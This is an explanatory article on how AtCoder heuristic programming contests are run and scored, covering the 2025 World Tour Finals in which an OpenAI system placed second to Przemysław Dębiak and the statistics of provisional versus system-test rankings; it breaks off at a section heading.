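# AI entrants in live heuristic programming contests and the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals

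## How is a heuristic contest run and scored?

In a heuristic programming contest, entrants write programs to solve one optimisation problem and compete on the quality of the programs' answers. The problem may concern delivery routes, work schedules or the movements of robots, and nobody, including the organisers, knows the best possible answer. The Japanese company AtCoder runs one of the largest such series, the AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC), which is online and open to anyone. Once a year it also invites twelve of the strongest entrants to Tokyo for the heuristic division of its World Tour Finals.

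AI systems have competed live in heuristic contests since 2025. That July, an OpenAI system came second at the World Tour Finals, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known online as Psyho. An agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI won an open AtCoder contest that December, and in July 2026 OpenAI's system won the heuristic match at the finals. Interpreting these results requires some knowledge of what contestants must do and how AtCoder ranks them.

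The open contests are either short, lasting about four hours, or long, lasting one to two weeks. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), a paper that turns past AHC problems into a benchmark for AI systems, reports that there were 49 rated contests up to May 2025 and that a typical contest had around 1,000 participants.

### Why nobody knows the best answer

Each contest has one task, which consists of a problem, its rules, its scoring and a method for generating inputs. Each input is called an instance.

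In AHC006, a four-hour contest whose statement Imajuku and colleagues reprint, entrants write a program that plans a delivery driver's route. The city is a square 800 units on a side with the office in the middle, and there are 1,000 orders, each pairing a restaurant with a customer. The program must pick exactly 50 orders and plan a route that starts and ends at the office and visits each chosen restaurant before the matching customer. Shorter routes score better. Each instance is a list of 1,000 orders at random coordinates, and the program has two seconds per instance.

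There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to pick the 50 orders, and for each pick more than 10¹⁴² permitted sequences of the 100 addresses. A problem with this many possibilities can still be easy if there is a shortcut. A hundred numbers have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible arrangements, for example, but a computer can sort them in an instant. Nobody has found such a shortcut for many routing, scheduling and planning problems. Many of them are NP-hard, which in practice means that every known exact method can take impractically long on large instances.

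Planning tasks are also difficult because early choices change what later ones can achieve. In AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*, the task of the 2025 World Tour Finals, robots on a grid have to reach their destinations. Before any robot moves, the program may add walls and sort the robots into groups that it can operate together. The value of a wall depends on the groups and on the commands that follow.

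In a heuristic contest, a program's score depends on how good its solution is. If the task is to find a short route, any valid route earns something, and a shorter one earns more. In most other programming contests, such as the International Olympiad in Informatics or AtCoder's own algorithm contests, a problem has an intended solution and the judge marks each program right or wrong. If the shortest route is 40 and the program prints 41, the program fails. AtCoder's *Introduction to Heuristics Contest*, a practice event for beginners with a scheduling task, explains the heuristic format as a search for better solutions where optimal ones are hard to find. Imajuku and colleagues note that people who go back to a task after the contest often beat the best score anyone reached during it.

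### Greedy search and simulated annealing

A heuristic is a method of searching for a good answer, with no guarantee of finding the best one. Two common heuristics are easy to compare on a small delivery route.

A van leaves a depot on a straight road, visits five stops in any order and finishes at the last one it visits. Stops A, B, C and D are 2, 4, 6 and 8 km east of the depot, and stop E is 3 km west. Five stops have only 120 possible orders, few enough to check them all. The shortest route goes west to E first and then east through the rest, for a total of 3 + 11 = 14 km.

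A greedy method builds its answer one step at a time, taking whatever looks best at each step and never going back on a choice. Here, the van always drives to the nearest unvisited stop. A is closer than E, so the van turns east, and from there the nearest stop is always the next one along. When the van reaches D, E is 11 km behind it, so the whole route is 8 + 11 = 19 km. Going to A first made the first leg one kilometre shorter but the whole route five kilometres longer.

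Simulated annealing starts from a complete answer, which may be the greedy one, and makes small random changes to it. Suppose each change swaps two consecutive stops. If the new route is the same length or shorter, the program keeps it. If the new route is longer by Δ, the program keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program lowers over time.

That willingness to accept a worse route matters here, because no single swap shortens the greedy one. A program that never accepted a longer route would stay at 19 km for good. The way out leads uphill first:

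| Order of stops | Length | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 19 km | (greedy route) |
| A B C E D | 26 km | +7 |
| A B E C D | 22 km | −4 |
| A E B C D | 18 km | −4 |
| E A B C D | 14 km | −4 |

At a temperature of 10, the program accepts the first swap about half the time, since e^(−0.7) is roughly 0.5. At a temperature of 1, it accepts the swap about once in 1,100 tries. The search therefore accepts longer routes more often early on than later. Since the program can store the shortest route it has found, exploring worse routes takes time but doesn't lose the best one.

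If the program could move a stop to any place in the order, it could put E at the front in a single step, without the detour. Much of the skill in a heuristic contest is in choosing which kinds of change to try, and in making each trial fast enough that the program can get through a great many before time runs out. Imajuku and colleagues observe that even when entrants have the right overall idea, their results can vary dramatically with implementation details and parameter settings.

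Contestants often combine the two methods. In *Weakpoint 解説*, the contestant miiitomi describes a solution to a task about breaking open treasure boxes with weapons. A greedy stage repeatedly picks the available weapon and unopened box that give the most damage. When no weapon is available, it attacks the weakest remaining box with bare hands. Simulated annealing then refines the plan.

### From submission to final ranking

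*Polyomino Mining*, AtCoder's official statement of a task from a long contest, describes an island of N × N squares that hides several oil fields. The program is given their shapes but not their positions. Drilling one square costs 1 and reveals how many fields lie under it. Surveying k squares at once costs 1/√k, so a survey of 25 squares costs 0.2, but the reading is noisy, and the noise grows with k. The program has to identify every square with oil under it at the lowest total cost, and each wrong guess costs 1.

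Before submitting a program, entrants can test it on as many practice instances as their own computers can generate and run. The problem statement specifies exactly how instances are generated (the side of the island, for example, is a random whole number from 10 to 20), and AtCoder supplies an instance generator, a local tester and a visualiser that draws what the program did.

The entrant then uploads source code. AtCoder compiles it and runs it on the provisional test, which for this task has 50 instances, each with a limit of three seconds and 1,024 MB of memory. The entrant receives a score but does not see the instances. A program that prints an illegal answer or exceeds the time limit scores zero on that instance only, but in AHC006 a failure on any instance gave the whole submission a score of zero.

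The score goes onto a provisional ranking that everyone can watch during the contest. In *Polyomino Mining*, the ranking counts only an entrant's latest submission that compiled, even if an earlier one scored higher.

Entrants can resubmit without penalty but must wait between submissions. The wait is 30 minutes in long open contests, and AtCoder kept it for AHC066 in 2026, whose rules also restrict some uses of generative AI. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* sets the wait at five minutes. At these intervals, an entrant can submit about 480 times in a ten-day contest and about 120 times in the ten-hour 2025 final. Entrants can get much more feedback from practice instances, which they can run without waiting.

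After the deadline, AtCoder runs a system test that determines the final ranking. It takes each entrant's last submission that compiled and runs it on a larger set of instances that were not in the provisional test. *Polyomino Mining* had 50 provisional instances and 3,000 in the system test. Using new instances removes most of the benefit of tuning a program to the peculiarities of the provisional ones. Because only the last submission counts, an entrant who submits a failed experiment just before the deadline is ranked on it. AtCoder also warns that execution times rise by several per cent in the system test because so many programs run at once, so a program that barely met the time limit during the contest may exceed it.

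AtCoder also lets anyone check that the organisers did not swap instances after seeing the programs. The generator builds each instance from a number called a seed, and the task statement includes a cryptographic hash of the file of seeds, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. AtCoder publishes the file only after the contest. Anyone can then compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the task statement.

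Some contests have no system test. AHC006 based its final ranking on each entrant's highest score during the contest, measured on 100 instances, and broke ties by earlier submission. Imajuku and colleagues describe this as the usual arrangement for short contests. AtCoder's rules for AHC059, which had a five-minute wait, also mention no system test. The World Tour Finals do have one, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* repeats the 2025 rule.

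### Absolute and relative scores

An absolute score depends on one entrant's answer and nothing else. In AHC006 a route of length T earned

absolute score = round(10⁸ / (1000 + T))

so a route of 4,000 units was worth 20,000 points and one of 5,000 units 16,667. AtCoder added up the points from all the instances. In *Polyomino Mining* the absolute score is in essence the total cost C multiplied by a million, and lower is better.

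Adding absolute scores works well as long as the instances resemble one another. The mining islands range from 100 to 400 squares, though, and costs on the biggest could easily drown out differences on the smallest. A relative score puts all instances on one scale by comparing each answer with the best on the same instance:

relative score = round(10⁹ × MIN / YOUR)

YOUR is the entrant's own absolute score and MIN is the lowest absolute score that any entrant achieved on that instance. The best entrant gets 10⁹ points, and an entrant with twice that absolute score gets half as many. The sample program in the task statement drills every square, for a total cost of 225 on an island 15 squares wide. If the best entrant's cost there was 9, the sample program earns 4 per cent of the maximum, even though its answer is correct.

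The appendix to *ALE-Bench* gives three versions of the relative score. AHC017 divided the lowest score by the entrant's own, which is the formula above without its multiplier. AHC016, where high scores were better, divided the entrant's own score by the highest. AHC025 used only the entrant's rank on each instance, so the size of the gaps between answers did not matter. The multiplier only sets the scale. In AtCoder's *Clarifications* for AHC025, the organisers admit that the system test used 10⁸ instead of 10⁹. They let the result stand after checking that the final ranking was the same with either value.

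The choice between absolute and relative scoring can decide who wins. Suppose three entrants' programs produce the following costs on one large and one small instance, with lower costs better and the multiplier left out:

| Entrant | Large instance | Small instance | Total cost | Relative scores | Relative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 1.000 + 0.333 | 1.333 |
| Ben | 1,200 | 120 | 1,320 | 0.750 + 0.833 | 1.583 |
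| Cleo | 1,500 | 100 | 1,600 | 0.600 + 1.000 | 1.600 |

Ana wins on absolute scores, because her lead on the large instance is bigger than any difference on the small one. On relative scores the order reverses and Cleo wins, because Ana's cost on the small instance is three times the best, which loses her two thirds of a point. If each instance were scored by rank, as in AHC025, the three would tie.

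Relative scoring also makes each total depend on who else is in the contest. If Ana is removed, the best cost on the large instance rises to 1,200. Ben's total becomes 1.833 and Cleo's 1.800, so Ben now wins, even though neither program has changed. Smaller shifts like this happen throughout a live contest, because AtCoder recalculates every relative score whenever a new submission arrives. It takes MIN from the entrants' latest submissions only. The list of submissions shows only the sum of absolute scores for each program, so an entrant who wants to know how an older version would rank now has to submit it again.

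### Qualifying for the World Tour Finals

Human finalists qualify through a calendar year of open contests. For the 2025 finals, AtCoder awarded points for the top 30 places in designated contests that began in 2024: 100 for first place, 75 for second, 60 for third, 26 for tenth and down to 1 for thirtieth. It then invited the twelve people with the highest totals in the heuristic division. In a field of about 1,000, a top-30 finish means placing in the best 3 per cent, and one win earns more points than three tenth places.

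For the 2026 finals, AtCoder kept the table but halved the points from short contests, so the winner of a four-hour contest earned 50 points, the same as fourth place in a long one. People who help to set a task cannot enter that contest, so AtCoder scales up their points from the others. For example, someone who missed one of eight equally weighted contests for this reason and earned 210 points in the other seven would be credited with 240. If two people tie for twelfth place, the one with the higher heuristic rating qualifies. This rating is separate from the one for algorithm contests, and AtCoder designed it to reward a person's best performances, so a bad result does not lower it. Finalists must compete on site in Tokyo, and if one cannot come, AtCoder invites the next person in the points table.

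## What happened at the 2025 World Tour Finals heuristic match?

AtCoder held the heuristic final in Tokyo on 16 July 2025. The finalists had ten hours, from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., to work on one task. An OpenAI system worked on the same task under the account name OpenAIAHC, in a special exhibition match that AtCoder (2025) had announced as "Humans vs AI". There was no parallel contest for the public, so the finalists are the only people to compare the AI with. Przemysław Dębiak won, and the OpenAI system came second.

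### The task

In *Group Commands and Wall Planning*, each instance is a 30 × 30 grid with 10 to 100 robots. Each robot has a random starting cell and a random destination. No two robots share a start or a destination, though one robot's destination may be another's start. A third of instances start with no walls, and the rest start with one or two straight walls, usually 10 to 20 cells long. These initial walls never cut off one part of the grid from another.

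Before the first move, the program may add walls between any neighbouring cells and must assign each robot to exactly one group. Neither the walls nor the groups can be changed later. AtCoder does not limit the number of added walls or penalise their use.

The program then moves the robots with two kinds of command. An individual command moves one robot one cell up, down, left or right. A group command moves every robot in a group one cell in the same direction. Each command counts as one operation, however many robots it moves. If a wall or another robot is in the way, the robot stays where it is. Within a group, the robots at the front move first, so a line of robots can advance together.

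The AtCoder formula for the absolute score is

absolute score = T + 100 × (sum of d over all robots)

where T is the number of operations and d is how far a robot finishes from its destination, counted in rows plus columns. Lower scores are better. A robot that finishes one cell away from its destination costs as much as 100 operations, so it nearly always pays to bring every robot home. A robot that reaches its destination and later moves off it gets no credit for having been there.

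An average instance has 55 robots, and two random cells on an open 30 × 30 grid are about 20 steps apart. A program that leaves every robot where it started therefore scores about 110,000, while one that moves each robot to its destination individually needs about 1,100 operations and scores about 1,100. The second program is easy to write, and contestants try to get as far below its score as they can. A plan needs at least as many operations as the longest single journey requires, but on an open grid that is at most 58, the distance between opposite corners. Group commands therefore have a lot of room to reduce the number of operations below 1,100.

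Unlike in the oil-field task, the program reads the whole instance at the start. It has two seconds to work and prints its walls, groups and commands together, so it can simulate a plan exactly before printing it. The task is hard because there are so many possible plans. The grid has 1,740 places where a wall could go, which allows more than 10⁵⁰⁰ layouts, not counting the choices of groups and commands.

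The final used relative scores, with the same formula as the oil-field task. The provisional test had 50 instances and the system test 2,000.

### How a wall saves operations

On its own, a group command moves all the robots by the same amount, but their destinations are all at different distances. A wall can correct this by stopping some robots while the others carry on.

For example, three robots, A, B and C, might start in columns 10, 12 and 14 of three different rows, far from the edges of the grid. Each has to reach column 15 of its own row. Moving them individually takes 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 operations.

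Groups help a little. If A and B form a group, three commands to the right bring B to its destination and A to column 13. A then needs two more moves and C needs one, for a total of six. No plan without added walls can do better. A needs five moves to the right, so every command in a five-operation plan would have to move A. B would need exactly three of those commands and C exactly one, so the three could not all share one group.

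Now suppose the program puts all three robots in one group and adds a wall on the right-hand side of column 15 in each of the three rows. It then gives the command "right" five times:

| Commands given | Column of A | Column of B | Column of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 1 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 15 (stopped by wall) |
| 3 | 13 | 15 | 15 (stopped by wall) |
| 4 | 14 | 15 (stopped by wall) | 15 (stopped by wall) |
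| 5 | 15 | 15 (stopped by wall) | 15 (stopped by wall) |

All three robots reach their destinations after five operations, for an absolute score of 5. Stopping after four would leave robot A one cell short and give a score of 104. If 5 is the best answer in the contest, the six-operation plan earns 83 per cent of the available points and the nine-operation plan 56 per cent.

The saving grows with the number of robots. Ten robots in ten different rows could all travel right in the same commands, each stopping at its own destination against a wall just beyond it. This would take only as many commands as the longest journey, instead of the sum of all ten. Robots can also stop one another. If two robots in the same row have neighbouring destinations, the first can stop against a wall and the second against the first.

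Walls can also change the spacing between robots in a group. Suppose robot P has to move three columns left, while robot Q, in the same group but another row, is already at its destination. If there is a wall directly to the right of P, the program can command the group to move right three times and then left three times. P stays put for the first three commands and then moves three columns left, while Q moves three columns right and comes back. This takes six operations, whereas moving P individually would take three. But if eight robots need the same shift, six group commands replace 24 individual ones. Because the program cannot regroup the robots partway through, this manoeuvre may be worthwhile even when a temporary group would have needed fewer operations.

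However, a wall that stops one robot in the right place also blocks any other robot that has to cross that line. A robot held by a wall on its right will still leave its destination if its group gets a command to move left. Parked robots get in the way too. With 55 robots on 900 cells, a 20-step journey would cross, on average, slightly more than one cell occupied by another robot.

### What walls are worth on a full-sized instance

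A rough calculation shows how much the overall scheme matters. We can again use 55 robots on an open grid and ignore collisions. If we sort the robots by the direction they need to travel (right and down, right and up, left and down, or left and up), each of the four groups has about 14 robots.

Without added walls, a sensible plan is to move each group by its typical distance, about nine cells horizontally and nine vertically, and then correct the robots individually. The group commands take about 70 operations in total. They leave each robot about 12 steps from home on average, so the corrections add roughly 640 individual commands.

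With ideal walls, each group moves horizontally until every robot in it has reached the right column, then vertically until every robot has reached the right row. The robot with the farthest to go in each direction determines how many commands the group needs. In a group of 14, the longest horizontal and vertical trips each average about 23 cells, so a group needs about 46 commands and the four groups need about 185 in total.

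| Scheme for 55 robots | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Every robot moved individually | 1,100 |
| Four groups, no added walls | 700 |
| Four groups, an ideal wall for every stop | 185 |

This scheme could not achieve the last figure on real instances, because walls and parked robots would block some of the journeys. Other ways of grouping the robots might do better or worse. Still, the difference between the rows is far larger than most fine-tuning could produce, since shortening the 700-operation plan by a tenth would only bring it down to 630.

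Fine-tuning matters once two entrants have similar schemes. Simulated annealing suits this task reasonably well, since a program can add or remove a piece of wall, change a command or move a robot to another group, then simulate the robots again to check whether the plan has become shorter. A plan of 300 commands to groups of 14 robots involves 4,200 robot steps, so a program that could simulate 100 million steps a second would run about 48,000 trials in two seconds. Changing an early command can also shift every later position of the robots in that group, so small improvements are harder to find than on the delivery route in the previous section.

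### The ten hours

Dębiak came to the final with a long record in programming contests. The University of Warsaw (2025), where he studied computer science, lists first places at the Imagine Cup in 2007 and the TopCoder Open in 2008. Edwards (2025) reports in *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* that he had also worked at OpenAI.

According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the AI took an early lead, briefly lost it, regained it, and held it until Dębiak overtook it at the last moment. The AI also changed its approach during the match and later used added walls.

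Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) gives a simpler version in which the AI led for most of the ten hours and then finished second. The two accounts are compatible if the AI was out of first place only briefly. Neither gives the time of any lead change. A spectator who discussed the match online thought the AI had regained first place about eight hours in, but was not sure. If that is right, its second spell in the lead lasted less than two hours, and most of its time in first place came earlier.

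The order of events is better established than the timing. It is reasonably clear that the AI led early, lost the lead and regained it, and that Dębiak passed it late. But "at the last moment" could mean the final few minutes or the final hour, which affects whether the AI had time to respond. At one submission every five minutes, an hour would have allowed about a dozen new attempts.

In all these accounts, "the lead" means first place in the provisional ranking. Relative scores shift whenever anyone finds a new best answer, so the lead can change even if neither the old leader nor the new one has just had a new idea.

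The AI's return to first place still suggests that it kept finding improvements for hours, instead of producing one good program at the start and then stalling. A strong first hour from an AI is not very surprising in a heuristic contest, because a fast programmer can submit a workable greedy method while others are still planning. Regaining the lead from human finalists later in the day is harder, because their programs have also improved by then.

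Dębiak announced his win while the results were still provisional. In a post quoted by Polskie Radio's *Polish programmer beats AI in prestigious coding contest* (2025), he wrote "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)" and added that his lead should be big enough to survive the final test. He may have taken first place very late, but he did not consider his lead narrow.

### The final scores

Dębiak stayed first and the AI second after the system test. Edwards gives the totals as 1,812,272,558,909 points for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI, a difference of about 9.5 per cent. These must be system-test scores, because the maximum score on the 50 provisional instances was 50 billion. The next section covers how the margin changed from the provisional ranking.

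A program that found the best answer to all 2,000 instances would earn two trillion points, a billion for each. Dębiak earned 90.6 per cent of that maximum and the AI 82.7 per cent. If the best plan for an instance took 300 operations, a plan worth 90.6 per cent of the points would take about 331 and one worth 82.7 per cent about 363.

Dębiak's program fell short of the maximum score by the equivalent of almost 188 whole instances. A program can lose at most one instance's worth of points on each instance, so someone else had a better answer on at least 188 of the 2,000. The real number was probably much higher, because a program that finishes close behind the best on an instance loses only a small part of its points there. A program wins under this scoring by doing well on nearly all instances, even if it is not the best on most of them.

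### Dębiak's solution and Iwata's assessment

Yoichi Iwata, the contest's administrator, called Dębiak's program "a completely different solution". He judged the AI better at optimisation but less creative than the human winner.

That distinction is fairly clear in this task. The programmer first chooses an overall scheme, including how many groups to use, whether walls should stop robots or guide them, and when to switch from group commands to individual ones to finish. The program then searches for the best walls and commands that the scheme allows, which benefits from fast code and many trials. In Iwata's view, the AI was better at this search, but Dębiak won because he had found a better scheme.

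The rough figures above show how this could happen. Under relative scoring, an entrant who perfects a weaker scheme can still lose to one whose better scheme is only half tuned. The difference in schemes would also explain why the winner came from behind. An unusual scheme often takes longer to program, and its author has little to submit until it works, while an entrant who improves a conventional program keeps gaining points.

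Other explanations also fit these events. Dębiak might have had his main idea in the first hour and spent the rest of the day making it work, in which case the timing of his late overtaking depended more on how long the programming took than on when he had the idea. Luck in choosing a direction also matters when everyone has only ten hours. The scores cannot distinguish these explanations, because they measure only how short the plans were. Iwata's opinion deserves attention because he ran the contest, but it is one expert's interpretation of one match.

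AtCoder often publishes an editorial, an article on how to solve the task, but *Group Commands and Wall Planning (System Test) Editorial* (2025) contains only two sets of detailed standings, one with OpenAI and one without. Readers can see who did well on which instances, but not why, because the page doesn't describe the rival methods.

Edwards concludes, much as Iwata did, that for the time being only humans could find unexpected approaches. That was a reasonable reading in July 2025, but Iwata's remark is best taken as a description of that year's system. Understanding AI reports that for the 2026 final the organisers picked a task designed to favour humans, and OpenAI's system won by a wide margin.

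### How many people competed?

Published accounts disagree about how many of the twelve human finalists competed. AtCoder (2025) named all twelve, including Dębiak, the day before the match.

Reports differ on how many people competed. Most from July 2025 indicate eleven humans and the AI. Edwards puts the AI ahead of ten human programmers, which makes eleven with Dębiak. Polskie Radio gives Dębiak eleven opponents, including the AI, and heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) places the AI second in a field of twelve. Understanding AI reports that Dębiak beat eleven other people as well as the AI, which makes twelve humans. The University of Warsaw mentions eleven participants without saying whether the AI is one of them.

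heise online takes its scores from Edwards's article and may have taken the size of the field from there too, so the reports may not be independent counts. A reporter who knew that the final had twelve places could easily have counted the AI as one of the twelve by mistake. Both figures could also be right, one for the people invited and the other for those who competed, if one of the finalists on AtCoder's list did not take part, but none of these accounts mentions an absence. The firm figure is twelve qualified finalists, and the AI finished ahead of either ten or eleven of them.

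### How OpenAI described the result

An OpenAI spokesperson told Edwards that second place in Tokyo was, as far as the company knew, AI's "first top-3 placement in a premier coding/math contest". Models like o3, a reasoning model released earlier in 2025, ranked among the top 100 in coding and mathematics contests, according to the spokesperson. The spokesperson also said such events let OpenAI test how well its models reason strategically, plan over long periods and improve their solutions by trial and error, "just like a human would".

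The claim about trial and error fits the match well, since entrants get a score for every attempt. The Decoder reports that the model worked on its own for the full ten hours. The claim about long-term planning is harder to check, because the ranking would look much the same whether a system improved by following a plan or by repeatedly making whatever change raised its score. If anything, Iwata's comment suggests repeated changes rather than a plan.

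The phrase "coding/math contest" also covers very different events. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's models were not good enough in 2025 to compete in the algorithm division of the same World Tour Finals. Finishing second in Tokyo against some of the world's best heuristic programmers was strong evidence of skill at heuristic tasks, but much weaker evidence of skill at contests in general.

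OpenAI said little about the system. Edwards describes it as a custom reasoning model similar to o3, and Understanding AI calls it an internal model trained to be especially strong at reasoning. The Decoder notes that the company did not disclose which model it used. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the same system on the task or determine how much of its performance came from the model and how much from the software around it.

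Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which also sponsored the final, replied to Dębiak's post with "Good job Psyho", Polskie Radio reports. Dębiak received the first prize of 500,000 yen. In another post, which Edwards quotes, he wrote that he had never expected so many people to be interested in programming contests.

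## What do hidden final instances rule out, and what did they change in 2025?

The provisional ranking at the 2025 final was based on only 50 instances, and each entrant could submit about 120 programs in ten hours and see every program's score. When an entrant uses these scores to choose a program, the chosen program's score tends to overstate its quality. AtCoder's system test removes this bias by running the chosen program on 2,000 instances that played no part in the choice. In 2025, Dębiak remained first and the AI second after the system test, but Dębiak's lead grew from 5.5 to 9.5 per cent.

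### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose an entrant writes several programs that would have the same average score over all the instances the generator can produce. Their averages on any particular 50 instances will still differ, because each program suits some instances better than others. If the entrant keeps the program with the highest average, its lead is due to luck and will not carry over to new instances.

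Let σ be the standard deviation of a program's score from one instance to the next, n the number of instances and m the number of programs. An average over n instances has a typical error of σ/√n. The chance that a normally distributed error exceeds t times its typical size falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among m programs, about one should therefore exceed the value of t for which m × e^(−t²/2) = 1, which is t = √(2 ln m). This gives

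expected overstatement ≈ (σ/√n) × √(2 ln m)

For illustration, take σ to be 10 per cent of the maximum score. With 120 submissions, √(2 ln m) is about 3.1. In percentage points of the maximum score, the results are:

| Instances | Typical error of one average | Overstatement, best of 10 programs | Overstatement, best of 120 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

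The bottom row assumes that entrants could choose between programs on 2,000 instances. In the real system test nobody makes that choice, so there is no upward bias, only the typical error of 0.2 points. The formula also slightly overestimates the bias for numbers like these. For 120 independent programs and 50 instances, a more exact calculation gives 3.6 points instead of 4.4.

The overstatement depends much more on the number of instances than on the number of submissions. Doubling the submissions to 240 raises it only from 4.4 points to 4.7, while quadrupling the instances halves it. Imajuku and colleagues report that the scores entrants see during an AHC are usually based on 50 to 300 hidden instances, so the 2025 final was at the bottom of that range. With 300 instances, the overstatement would have been 1.8 points.

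In practice, the scores of an entrant's programs are strongly correlated, because the programs all run on the same 50 instances and most are small revisions of the one before. An instance that suits one version usually suits the next, so it raises both scores without affecting the choice between them. If the correlation between the scores of any two versions is ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9 the 4.4 points become 1.4, and at 0.99 they become 0.4. An entrant who spends the afternoon adjusting one parameter can therefore be misled much less than one who tries 120 unrelated programs.

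The programs usually differ in quality, so a high score partly reflects merit. If the true averages of an entrant's programs have a standard deviation of 2 points and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 1.4, about two thirds of a program's lead over the entrant's other programs is real and one third disappears on new instances. Submitting the program with the highest score is still the right decision in that case, but the entrant should expect it to do less well than its score suggests.

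### Practice instances

Entrants have little reason to tune a program to the provisional instances if they can test it better on instances they generate themselves. AtCoder supplied an instance generator for the 2025 final, as it does for open contests. Running 2,000 practice instances at two seconds each takes a little over an hour on one processor core, or about four minutes on 16 cores, which is less than the wait between two submissions. The average score from that run is about six times as precise as the average from the provisional test.

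A careful entrant would therefore choose between versions on practice instances, and use the provisional test mainly to check that the program runs on AtCoder's machines. Entrants can't calculate their relative scores on practice instances, because that requires the best answer any entrant found, and someone testing at home knows only their own. An entrant who sees a rival far ahead in the provisional ranking may abandon a weak scheme, but a rough score is enough for that decision.

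Memorising the provisional instances would not have been worth the effort either. In principle, a program could leak details of a hidden instance through its score, for example by making extra moves in proportion to a robot's starting position. After reconstructing the instance, the entrant could spend an hour computing an excellent plan and store it in the next submission. But every start and destination is one of 900 cells, so describing an instance with 55 robots takes about 330 digits, and an entrant could recover only about six from each score. They would need around 55 submissions per instance and could reconstruct only about two of the 50 during the contest.

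### New instances, a new task and one final program

Besides using new instances in the system test, AtCoder sets a new task for each contest and tests only each entrant's last submission. These measures guard against different problems.

AtCoder's rules for the final exclude the provisional inputs from the system test, although one spectator online mistakenly described the provisional results as based on a subset of the final data. A program therefore lost any advantage it got from peculiarities of those 50 inputs. The published fingerprint of the seeds also prevented anyone from later picking instances to favour Dębiak or OpenAI.

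The system test measures how well a program handles the kind of instance its author knew to expect, because the new instances come from the same generator as the old ones, with the same limits on robots and walls. In 2025, for example, the generator never put an initial vertical wall between any of the five leftmost columns or any of the five rightmost. An entrant could build a program around such regularities and lose nothing in the system test. The same program might do badly in a warehouse with 500 robots, or in one where every robot was heading for the same loading dock.

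A live contest guards against prior knowledge by using a new task, which everyone sees for the first time when the contest starts. New instances of an old task would not reveal whether an entrant already had a polished program for it, or whether an AI model had learned solutions to it in training, because a good program would do well on those instances too. This is a concern with benchmarks such as ALE-Bench, which consists of 40 past tasks. Contestants like miiitomi have published explanations of their solutions to old heuristic tasks, and these may be in the training data of later models.

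A new task may still call for familiar methods. Imajuku and colleagues write that short contests sometimes have tasks on which fairly standard approaches work, such as simulated annealing or beam search, which builds answers step by step and keeps only the most promising few at each step. They find that success in long contests more often depends on repeated refinement. Results on one task also don't show how the same entrants would rank on another, whether there are 2,000 instances or many more.

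Because AtCoder tests only the last submission, entrants must choose a program before they know its final score. If AtCoder ran all 120 of an entrant's programs and counted the best, luck would again inflate the result, by up to 0.7 points in the example above, and entrants who submitted more often would gain more. Some short contests, such as AHC006, do work this way. A four-hour contest with 100 instances and a five-minute wait between submissions allows about 48 submissions, so under the same assumptions luck could inflate the result by up to 2.8 points. With no system test, that inflation would stay in the final ranking.

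The last-submission rule does not limit how many programs an entrant can try in private. An entrant with more computing power can compare more versions on more practice instances and submit a better program as a result. The system test would correctly rate that program as better, regardless of the resources used to produce it.

### The lead before and after the system test

Dębiak wrote in a post of 17 July that the results were official and that his lead over the AI had increased from 5.5 to 9.5 per cent. ITC.ua's *Humans are still better* (2025) reproduces the post. Galka Reczko's *'Humanity has prevailed (for now!)'* (2025) gives the same two figures, quite possibly from the same post.

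The final figure matches the totals that Edwards gives, which also appear in GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025). The gap would be 8.7 per cent of Dębiak's own score, so he was measuring his lead as a percentage of the AI's score, and presumably did the same for the 5.5 per cent. That earlier figure is harder to check because none of these accounts gives the provisional totals.

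If Dębiak took the 5.5 per cent from the closing provisional standings, both figures compare the same two programs. Only the set of instances and, to a small extent, the speed of the machines changed, so neither an improvement to his program nor a bad final submission by the AI explains why his lead grew.

The percentages also do not show whose score changed. If Dębiak earned 90.6 per cent of the maximum in the provisional test, as he did in the system test, the AI must have dropped from about 85.9 per cent to its final 82.7. If the AI had 82.7 per cent in both tests, Dębiak must have risen from about 87.3 per cent to 90.6. Overfitting by the AI would explain a drop in its own score but not a rise in Dębiak's. In both cases the gap widened from less than five percentage points of the maximum score to almost eight.

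### Relative scoring

Both tests used relative scores, and in both the best answer on each instance came from the same entrants' last submissions. The growth in the lead therefore can't come from a change in scoring method or from new rivals. But relative scoring affects what a lead of 9.5 per cent means.

When we compare two entrants on a single instance, the best answer cancels out. If Dębiak's plan takes 300 operations and the AI's takes 330, Dębiak earns 10 per cent more points whether the best plan in the contest takes 300 or 200. If his plans had been shorter than the AI's by the same proportion on every instance, a lead of 9.5 per cent would mean they took 8.7 per cent fewer operations.

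But the proportion surely varied, and when it does, other entrants' answers can change the size of a lead as well as the order of finish. Suppose program X needs 200 operations on one instance and 300 on another, while program Y needs 250 and 300. If no entrant beats X on either instance, X scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Y scores 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, so X leads by 11 per cent. If a third entrant then solves the first instance in 100 operations, X's total drops to 1.5 and Y's to 1.4. X's lead shrinks to 7 per cent, although neither program has changed, because the third entrant's answer has reduced the weight of the instance on which X was ahead.

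Relative scoring could similarly have kept Dębiak's provisional lead down if other finalists had exceptionally good answers on the instances where he was furthest ahead of the AI. But those finalists ran the same programs in the system test, so this would explain the change only if such instances were more common among the provisional 50 than among the final 2,000. That would be luck in the draw, so relative scoring can add to sampling noise but is not a separate explanation.

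### Could chance explain the change?

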